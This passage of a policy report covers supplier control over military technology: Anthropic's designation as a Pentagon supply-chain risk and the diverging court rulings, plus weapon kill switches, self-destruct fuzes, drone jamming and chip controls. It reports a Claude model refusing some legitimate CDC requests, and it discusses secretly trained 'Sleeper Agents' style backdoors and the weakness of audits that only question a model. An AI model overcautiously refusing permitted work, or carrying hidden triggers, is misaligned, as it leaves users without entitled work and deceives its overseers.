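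Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business and has an obvious interest in the result. But the government submitted nothing to contradict him, and it relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing in its own arguments. So the claim that Anthropic could disable models mid-operation seems to be wrong for models on the Pentagon's systems. It would be far more plausible for a commercial customer that uses Claude on servers Anthropic controls.

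Michael's claim about drift is also wrong as he stated it. A deployed Claude model doesn't learn from new data, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software but has to train a new model to replace it. Engineers more often use "drift" to mean that the world changes while the model stays the same. That is a real problem, because an unchanged model may misjudge a new enemy vehicle, but it can happen without the supplier doing anything.

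The government changed its argument as the case went on. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it.

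This narrower fear can't be dismissed on technical grounds, because a model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. A supplier could in principle train in a trigger like that of the "Sleeper Agents" models, and would not need access to the model after delivery. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude version before approving it, by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. These tests should catch a general loss of skill but would probably miss a rare trigger, since auditors have done badly when they could only question a model.

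Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic ever trained a flaw into a model before delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The danger of such a flaw is therefore a reason to examine every supplier's models more closely, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

Michael's complaint about permission had more support. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their two forbidden uses. An officer in the middle of an attack would have good reason to dislike that. But Anthropic had no means of stopping the use, so the call would have decided only whether the contract allowed it.

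Refusals trained into a model restrict its user more directly. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, presumably because they resembled dangerous ones. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and the court saw no sign of malice. Still, an intelligence officer who had the same problem during urgent work would have to wait for help or use another model.

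Anthropic could also decline to supply the next version. The armed forces would keep a working model, but it would fall behind competing models over a period of months. This would take effect much more slowly than the Starshield cap, giving the user time even for a migration as slow as the Pentagon's.

Claude reached the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms, and whoever runs the servers could presumably stop the service. OpenAI may have more control under its agreement than Anthropic had, because OpenAI runs the models itself. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which could not reach its models, and signed with OpenAI, which says it can reach its own. This suggests that technical control was not the Pentagon's main concern.

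### The cases compared

| Case | Remote off command | Control of a live service | Refusal of updates and parts | Refusal of permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fleets abroad | No evidence of one; the programme office denies it | Washington could cut access to the logistics network; no known cut to a fleet in service | The main danger: combat value would fall first, then the number of jets able to fly | American policy bars independent tests at home |
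| Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine | None reported | Used several times; the 2026 speed cap took effect overnight, without notice | None reported | Hegseth cited the terms of service |
| American intelligence for Ukraine | None; weapons kept working | Used: a pause of about a week in March 2025 | Washington paused arms deliveries in the same period | No known role |
| Microsoft and an Israeli unit | None reported | Used: some storage and AI services ended seven weeks after the first press report | None reported | Used: the terms forbid mass surveillance |
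| Claude on Pentagon systems | None, on the court's evidence | Out of Anthropic's hands; the companies running the servers may have it | Anthropic could withhold the next version, with effects over months | Two forbidden uses, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

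## Do built-in off switches and self-destruct mechanisms make weapons safer?

The Starshield speed cap stopped Ukrainian drones through a control their owners had never asked for, but owners sometimes do want a way to stop their own weapons. An army may need to call back a drone that has picked the wrong truck, or make a lost one useless to whoever finds it. But an enemy who learns how to trigger the same mechanism can use it too. The size of this danger depends largely on whether the mechanism responds to a clock or sensor inside the weapon or to a message from outside.

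### How the mechanisms work

The simplest off switch is an operator abort. The operator watches the weapon's camera feed and, if the target turns out to be an ambulance, sends a command to break off the attack. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade attack drones, advertises this as a "wave-off". It works only while the operator has a link to the weapon. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the link, according to Just Security, and the operator could not have stopped the attack at that point.

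With timed expiry, a weapon stops working on a set date unless its owner renews it. The owner writes a message that names the weapon and a new date, then signs it with a secret key. The weapon checks the signature with a matching public key and, if it's valid, accepts the new date. The public key can't produce signatures, so someone who takes the weapon apart and copies the key still can't forge a renewal.

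A permissive action link is an electronic lock on a nuclear weapon. According to War on the Rocks, someone must enter the correct code before the warhead arms, and the lock is intended mainly to protect warheads in transit and storage. It can't recall a missile after launch.

Self-destruct fuzes set off a munition's own charge after a delay. A self-deactivating munition stops working when a part it needs, usually a battery, runs down. Neither mechanism needs an outside signal, but self-deactivation leaves the explosive in the ground.

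The last mechanism destroys information. Engineers encrypt the weapon's software and model weights and keep the decryption key in memory that goes blank without power. If someone opens the case, a switch cuts the power, which erases the key and leaves the data unreadable. This is one form of anti-tamper protection, which covers measures to stop a captor from extracting or changing what is inside a weapon. This protection relies on the chip that guards the key, and the Actel chip had a way in that its customers didn't know about.

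### What scattered mines have shown

Mines provide some of the best evidence on self-destruct fuzes, because armies have used them for decades and clearance teams have counted what was left. The main international standard is *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United Nations' treaty status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, listed 107 parties in July 2025.

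The protocol sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail 1% of the time and still meet the standard, because 1% of 10% is one in 1,000.

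The same figures apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no percentages for these mines.

These are standards for design, and mines have failed more often in the field than in tests. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. Based on tests, the Pentagon had expected about one in 10,000 to fail. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office reported that a contractor clearing one sector of the Kuwaiti battlefield had found nearly 2,000 of them. Even if none remained anywhere else, the failure rate was about 1.7%, which is well within the protocol's 10% limit but more than a hundred times the rate the Pentagon had expected. Most of the mines the contractor found had probably stopped working when their batteries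 died, but a clearance team can't safely assume so.

The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuze, gave a similar result. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern studied strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and put its failure rate at about 10%, compared with about 1% in tests. Part of the reason seems to be that the self-destruct mechanism depended on the main fuze. If a bomblet didn't arm properly as it fell, its self-destruct timer didn't start either. The protocol's arithmetic depends on the back-up working when the first mechanism fails, and a battery that runs down regardless is more likely to do that than a second fuze that shares parts with the first.

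Most strike drones fall outside these rules, because the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and set off by the presence of a person or vehicle. But some drones in Ukraine land beside roads and wait for traffic. If such a drone attacked passing trucks by itself, a lawyer could plausibly call it a scattered anti-vehicle mine, and then only the weaker rule would apply.

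### Zittrain's proposal for exported arms

When the Iraqi army fled Mosul in June 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured three divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including tanks and helicopters. The United States then began air strikes, partly against this equipment. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of internet law, responded with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* in Scientific American. He noted that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple let owners disable stolen phones, and asked why far more dangerous products lacked the same feature.

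Zittrain preferred timed expiry to a stop command. Any weapon with onboard electronics could stop working after a certain date unless it received a coded renewal from one of several satellites. The owner would routinely send renewals unless someone had stolen the weapon. The owner could then disable a stolen weapon without having to get a message through to a thief who doesn't want to receive it. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about eight weeks after it took Mosul, so tanks that needed renewing every 30 days would have stopped before then if the scheme had worked.

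He saw three possible holders of the key:

- The recipient. Iraq's government could have disabled the tanks that ISIS paraded. This is the easiest version to sell, but it fails if the government collapses or the captors also get the key.
- The supplier state. Zittrain wrote that this would turn weaponry "into a service rather than a product", and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. It would also add a fast and complete means of pressure to the slower one that suppliers already have through updates and spare parts.
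- The UN Security Council. A permanent member could veto any shutdown, so Zittrain thought it would work only in rare cases of broad agreement, such as the arms embargo against al-Qaeda.

Zittrain admitted that a switch might fail when needed or, worse, that an enemy might hack and use it. He also worried that switches would make governments more willing to export arms, which would leave the world worse off if whoever captured the weapons learned to bypass the switches. In *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (Johnson and Alluri, 2015), he said he probably shouldn't have used the term "kill switch", because he meant an open feature that buyers had accepted. He compared the problem to landmines, whose buyers may not care that they last six years if they expect a shorter war.

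### What his critics got right

*Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, linked to the essay without taking a side, and his readers wrote the most detailed replies. Most of them used pseudonyms, so their claims can be judged only by the reasoning behind them, some of which is good.

Several readers pointed out that a captor with a workshop and enough time can replace the part that checks for a renewal. One thought a switch would therefore work only once, as a surprise. Another replied that it could work in a weapon such as the F-35, which needs so much software that nobody could use it without the original system. The strike drone is an intermediate case. A captor could fit his own flight controller and reuse the motors and the charge, but without the original software he would need his own vision model.

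A reader who seemed to know about missiles objected that the clock would have no power, since a missile may spend twenty years in a bunker completely switched off. An engineer could add a long-life battery, or have the missile get the date from a satellite when it is switched on, but either would be one more thing that could fail just before someone needed to fire.

Soldiers may also bypass a control that gets in their way. In 1991 the United States was deliberately reducing the accuracy of its civilian satellite-navigation signal. Its own forces had too few military receivers, so soldiers bought civilian ones, and the military turned the restriction off for the rest of the Gulf War.

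One reader suggested a more modest plan than Zittrain's, in which large weapons would have locks like permissive action links, commanders would hold the codes, and crews would unlock the weapons before a mission. If an enemy overran a depot, the defenders would only have to destroy the codes. This seems the most workable version for tanks and missiles in storage, since it needs no satellites and an enemy can't use it to stop a weapon already in action. However, it wouldn't prevent an enemy from using weapons captured while unlocked.

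### Destroying nuclear missiles in flight

American officers had argued about remote destruction long before Zittrain. Missiles in flight tests usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if the missile went off course. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear missiles, refused to put the same device on operational ones. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who explains that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command from 1957 to 1964, warned that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give enemy agents a chance to turn missiles into duds.

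Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon involved in an accident. As far as he could find, neither country could do this to a missile in flight, and there was no official American study of the idea.

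In Frankel's design, satellites would detect the launch and a command centre would determine whether it was authorised. If it wasn't, a satellite would relay a destruct code to the missile. The code would be a random number matching one stored in the missile. With a 32-digit binary code and a missile that accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code.

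He worried more about thieves stealing the codes than about anyone guessing them, and he proposed several defences. The armed forces could change the codes regularly and keep them in separate places, each holding the codes for only some of the missiles. They could also split a code so that a thief would have to rob two or more centres to assemble it. Finally, he proposed a second code that would permanently turn off a missile's destruct circuit. If a president irrevocably decided to fight a nuclear war, officers would send this second code to make any stolen destruct codes useless.

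On paper, this answers Strategic Air Command's objection fairly well. Retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted were still uneasy, mainly because the device would add complexity and make a missile less reliable. His last safeguard is also specific to nuclear weapons, because it assumes that the destruct circuit is there for accidents and can be turned off in a real war. An army needs a drone's recall function during a war, for example when it has launched the drone on purpose and then sees that the target is an ambulance, so it can't turn the function off then.

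Frankel's proposal for cruise missiles applies more closely to drones. He suggested that a destruct message could make the missile disarm its warhead, turn towards an uninhabited area and climb so that others could see it. An enemy who stole the code could still waste the missile, but couldn't blow it up near the people who had launched it.

### What a drone should do when it hears nothing

If a weapon breaks off its attack when it loses its operator's signal, an enemy can stop it by jamming, without a stolen code. Suppose a strike drone needs a "continue" signal every 30 seconds. At 120 km/h it covers one kilometre in that time, so a jammer that blocks the signal along one kilometre of road will stop every such drone. If the drone may carry on for ten minutes without the signal, the jammer has to cover 20 kilometres, but the operator may also be unable to recall the drone for 20 kilometres.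 Jamming won't stop a drone that carries on indefinitely without the signal, but nobody can recall it while the jamming lasts.

Restricting a weapon to one area can raise the same problem. Zittrain mentioned a proposal to give Syrian rebels anti-aircraft missiles that would use satellite navigation to work only in that theatre. One of Schneier's readers noted that satellite navigation jammers cost a few hundred dollars. If the missiles could not fire without a satellite signal, the Syrian air force could jam the signal and fly safely. If they could fire without one, a terrorist could use a jammer to fire a missile at an airport in New Jersey.

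The choice is easier for a tank than for a drone. A tank that needs monthly renewal keeps working unless an enemy blocks every renewal for weeks, which few could do except in a siege. A drone's flight may last only half an hour, so a useful renewal interval would have to be minutes or seconds.

Both armies in Ukraine have partly avoided the dilemma by controlling drones through a long optical fibre that unwinds from a spool. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the operator can see the target and abort until the last moment. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

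Another partial solution is to put the limits inside the drone. Before launch, the soldier could set a time limit for the attack and a geofence like the one on DARPA's helicopter. The drone would check the time limit with its clock and the geofence by comparing the ground with a stored map. A jammer couldn't easily trigger these limits, and they would keep a lost drone from attacking a truck in the next town an hour later.

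The time limit has to suit the target. An example in Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It's unclear whether the original order still covers a single tank found nearby, or one that was never in the formation. A ten-minute limit would have ended the mission before that question arose, but the attack would have failed.

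### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive comes close to requiring internal limits of this kind. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

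A jammed drone can't request more input, so under this rule it has to stop by itself once it reaches a limit. But the directive doesn't require it to stop merely because it has lost its link. The directive also doesn't specify a time or distance and leaves commanders to set limits that suit the mission, so a generous limit would comply but might restrain the drone very little.

The directive requires that operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Only operator-supervised weapons must let a person end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Other autonomous weapons could meet the rules with a timer.

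The directive requires anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity that match the harm an intruder could do. Its definition of failure includes jamming, cyber-attacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, as well as ordinary malfunctions. Designers therefore have to consider that an enemy could learn to use an off switch, as well as that the switch might not work. The directive also states that reducing failures doesn't mean minimizing risk by never attacking, so designers should not make a weapon stop at every doubtful signal.

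It sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the mine protocol, which sets a limit of 10%, and it exempts mines from its rules. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review that checks whether a new autonomous weapon meets these requirements. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. Those reports could eventually show how often these limits fail in use, as clearance teams' counts did for mines.

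### A fleet of 1,000 drones

A hypothetical example shows why a failure rate is a poor way to judge an off switch. An army launches 1,000 strike drones, each designed to destroy itself if its time runs out before it finds a target, and none finds one. If 5% of the self-destruct fuzes fail, about 50 drones land intact. If the failures are independent, the number will usually be between 36 and 64, which the army can plan for. But if a bad batch of fuzes went into the whole fleet, the number could be much higher.

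Now suppose the army also wants a command that disables drones in flight, and gives all 1,000 drones the same key. If there is a 1% chance that an enemy steals the key during the campaign, the average loss is ten drones, fewer than the earlier 50. The army will probably lose none, but the danger is the 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once, most likely when the loss would help the enemy most.

Separate keys help only if the army also stores them in different places, as Frankel recognized. In the table, each store of keys has a 1% chance of being stolen, and thefts from different stores are independent.

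| Design | Drones affected on average | Chance of a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct fuzes that fail 5% of the time | 50 left intact | Almost no chance that all 1,000 fail |
| One shared disabling key | 10 disabled | 1% chance of losing all 1,000 |
| 1,000 separate keys in one store | 10 disabled | 1% chance of losing all 1,000 |
| 1,000 separate keys in ten stores | 10 disabled | 9.6% chance of losing at least 100; almost no chance of losing all 1,000 |

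Using ten stores instead of one makes it nearly ten times as likely that at least one will be robbed. Most armies would probably accept that risk to avoid losing the whole fleet in a single robbery.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. In a simple design like Frankel's, the weapon stores the secret number that disables it. If the whole fleet shared one number, each of the 50 drones that failed to destroy themselves would carry the code for disabling the rest, and the enemy could look for it in the wreckage instead of breaking into a headquarters. If each drone had its own number, the enemy could use it to disable only the drone he already had. Signed commands would be safer still, because the drone would contain only the public key.

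The harm from a stolen key also depends on what the command does. If the command lands the drones, the army loses them, but if it sets off their charges, it could kill soldiers unpacking them.

### What captors have learned from drones

Erasure on capture matters more for a drone than for a piloted aircraft, because a drone has no crew to destroy its equipment. When an American EP-3 spy plane made an emergency landing in China in 2001, its crew attacked the equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it, but failed to destroy everything.

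On 4 December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone, over Iran. Four days later Iranian television showed it almost intact. Iran said its electronic-warfare unit had brought the aircraft down, while American officials blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his colleagues had jammed the control link and then sent false satellite-navigation signals to make the drone land in Iran instead of at its base, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed this.

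Iran later displayed drones with much the same shape, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that it said was modelled on the RQ-170. It isn't clear how much of the original's electronics Iran could read or copy.

If the engineer's story is true, a self-destruct command might never have reached the drone. A charge that went off automatically when the drone lost contact might have kept it out of Iranian hands, but it would have let anyone with a good enough jammer destroy an expensive aircraft, perhaps over a friendly country. Erasing the keys would not have hidden the shape of the wings, but it would have been the safest of the three, since a false alarm would have destroyed only data and perhaps ended a mission.

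Drones are routinely captured in Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence has taken apart recovered examples of the Russian V2U drone and published lists of their parts, including an Nvidia computing module. Someone who captures a drone that carries its own vision model can also get a copy of the model. They could then test camouflage patterns against it until they found one it failed to detect, even if no one had planted a backdoor.

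Some Ukrainian drones reportedly carry malicious software meant to punish anyone who captures and studies them. According to reports from April 2025, it could damage the USB port of a computer connected to the drone, block attempts to install new software, or reveal the location of anyone who flew the drone again. The evidence was mostly video from soldiers, so it's hard to know how common this is. Unlike an erased key, such software could also harm Ukrainian technicians if they connected a recovered drone without knowing which version it carried.

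### The dispute over AI chips

Since 2025 the United States, China and Nvidia have argued over similar controls in the chips that train and run large AI models. American officials wanted to stop smugglers from taking these chips to China. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. It would also have the government study further mechanisms, possibly including ways to change how smuggled chips function.

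A seller can check a chip's location without building in an off switch. A server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A seller could use this test to detect that a chip sold to Malaysia is not there, but the test couldn't disable the chip.

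In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS discussed going further, with chips that would need a renewable licence to run at full power. This is similar to Zittrain's timed expiry, with the supplier or its government controlling the licence.

China treated the idea as a threat. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building one in would create a weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit. Strategic Air Command had made much the same objection to such mechanisms in its missiles. By December 2025 Nvidia had nevertheless built optional software that let customers check where their chips were. Cotton's bill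 was still before Congress at the start of 2026.

Reber's objection is strong against a remote stop command with one shared key, since anyone who stole the key could shut down chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. It is weaker against a location check, where the worst result of a stolen key is probably a false report. Its strength against a renewable licence is somewhere between the two. Jamming would matter less than it does for a drone, because a data centre stays in one place and a licence could last for months. But a smuggler who owned the chip could spend years trying to defeat the licence check, and a supplier could shut down an honest customer by refusing to renew.

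Armed forces outside the United States have their own reason to follow this dispute, because many of them build Nvidia modules into drones. The American proposals mostly concern much larger chips, but if Congress later extended licensing to the small ones, a Ukrainian or Polish drone maker would need to know how long its modules would work without a renewed license and who could refuse to renew it.

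## Does a supply-chain risk require a hostile supplier? The Anthropic rulings

American law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that it considers a supply-chain risk. The exclusion can cover subcontracts as well as direct contracts, so the supplier can't return as part of another company's product. A chip maker that hides a trojan in a radar is clearly such a risk. In 2026, two federal courts had to decide whether an American company could also be a supply-chain risk because it openly refused to allow two uses of its product. The courts ruled under different statutes and reached different conclusions.

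### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. The company's terms already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk until their dispute over those terms became public.

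The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

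The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March, designating Anthropic under two statutes. On 4 March his under secretary Emil Michael, who was still negotiating, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

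Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott order and one of the designations. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

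The final rulings also diverged. Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

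For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of subcontracts for them. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its non-military work with defence contractors.

### Two statutes, one word apart

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defence authorisation act for 2011 because it was concerned that a globalised electronics industry had exposed military networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the second statute's definition of supply-chain risk and its procedure.

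| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product or the data on it |
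| Who may use the power | The defence secretary | The head of any agency it covers |
| What it protects | National security systems, including computers built into weapons | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Main procedural check | An explanation to Congress of the lesser measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency head may delay in an urgent case |
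| Where a supplier can sue | In this dispute, a federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

The change from "an adversary" to "any person" partly explains how two courts could disagree about the same dispute. The use of "maliciously" is less conclusive because it modifies only one of the verbs in each statute. A reader could infer that the other verbs require no malice, or that Congress was listing several kinds of malicious act.

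The government had little experience using either power. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented, and the law blog Notice & Comment describes the 2018 act as "rarely used". The nearest public precedent appears to be a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss software company, which the Director of National Intelligence issued under a related power in the 2018 act. Section 3252 allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses about an exclusion, so there may have been earlier exclusions that were never made public.

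### Judge Lin: open disagreement is not subversion

Lin's case involved only Section 3252. She read it as a law against "covert acts or hacks", and a published contract term is neither. A 2010 Senate report had explained the law as a defence against counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

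The government replied that Anthropic's hostile public statements made it more likely to commit sabotage. Lin found nothing in the record to support that claim. Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon had them, and although it might in theory tamper with a future version, so might many other software suppliers. The only remaining justification was the Pentagon's loss of trust. Lin reasoned that if a secretary could exclude any company he found arrogant or hard to trust, the statute's definition would no longer restrict him.

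She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps. The statute requires letters to congressional committees to discuss less intrusive measures. Hegseth declared that none was available, but his letters didn't discuss any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

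The obvious lesser measure was to stop buying Claude. Government lawyers said this would not address Claude supplied through a subcontractor, and Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred. Her answer is weakened by the rule's exemption for commercial off-the-shelf products, since a subcontractor might well buy Claude as one. But Michael had not mentioned subcontractors as a reason for the designation in his memorandum, so the government seems to have added the argument later.

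Lin concluded that the real purpose was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that its behaviour "through the press" increased the risk. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that Hegseth didn't fear the company, since he would hardly want to compel supplies from a saboteur. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a commander can think a model indispensable and still worry about its maker's control over it.

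Michael's "very close" email is harder for the government to explain. The government could have argued that the new contract would have removed the danger. But its lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, in which case no contract would have removed the danger. It is difficult to see why Michael would want to sign one with a company he had called hostile two days earlier.

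Anthropic also won on procedure, because it had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. The government won on Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. The judgment does not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

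### Judge Katsas: what a supplier does matters, not why

The D.C. Circuit case concerned Section 4713, under which the danger can come from "any person". Anthropic argued that Congress had still meant hostile states and other bad actors. Gregory Katsas, in an opinion joined by Neomi Rao, concluded that the statute's verbs did not require a bad motive or secrecy.

Katsas gave "manipulate" and "deny" plain dictionary meanings, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains. To manipulate can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny can mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is manipulating the model's design to deny the user some of its functions. The company may have excellent reasons, but Katsas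 held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why".

The majority relied on three facts. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

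Lin described the third fact differently. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The two accounts are compatible. Lin was looking for a reason to suspect sabotage, and the executive's question didn't give her one. Under Katsas's reading, the Pentagon's uncertainty supported the designation even if the question was innocent.

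The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that had succeeded in San Francisco. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for wanting more regulation of AI. It thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it received a letter on 4 March but the determination itself only on 19 March.

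A month earlier the same court had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, in a case about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Lin cited that ruling for the principle that the government must normally warn a company before attaching such a label. The 2018 act lets an agency head delay the warning for an urgent reason. Still, it is odd that the Chinese company had a stronger right to advance notice than the American one.

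A test based only on a supplier's conduct would also expose the Pentagon's other AI suppliers to exclusion, because every major language model refuses some requests. These suppliers have agreed to lawful use in their contracts, but that doesn't remove refusals trained into their models. Section 4713 permits exclusion but doesn't require it, so the Pentagon may treat two companies differently for the same conduct. Under such a test, the decision to exclude a supplier would therefore depend a good deal on the secretary's reasons.

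### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen Henderson, the third judge, had indicated her view at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as saying she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" despite Michael's best efforts. In her dissent, she applied the same rules of interpretation as Katsas, also considered the act's history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She wrote that the risk it had in mind came from "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

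"Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the rest. A parent who forbids a child to hit, kick or otherwise touch his brother probably doesn't mind if they shake hands. Katsas's dictionary meaning of "manipulate" is a correct one, but it would also cover an engineer who skilfully arranges a circuit as the customer ordered.

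Henderson pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her. He argues that what members of Congress said about the threats they had in mind supports a different reading than the dictionary does, though he accepts that such history does not decide a case by itself.

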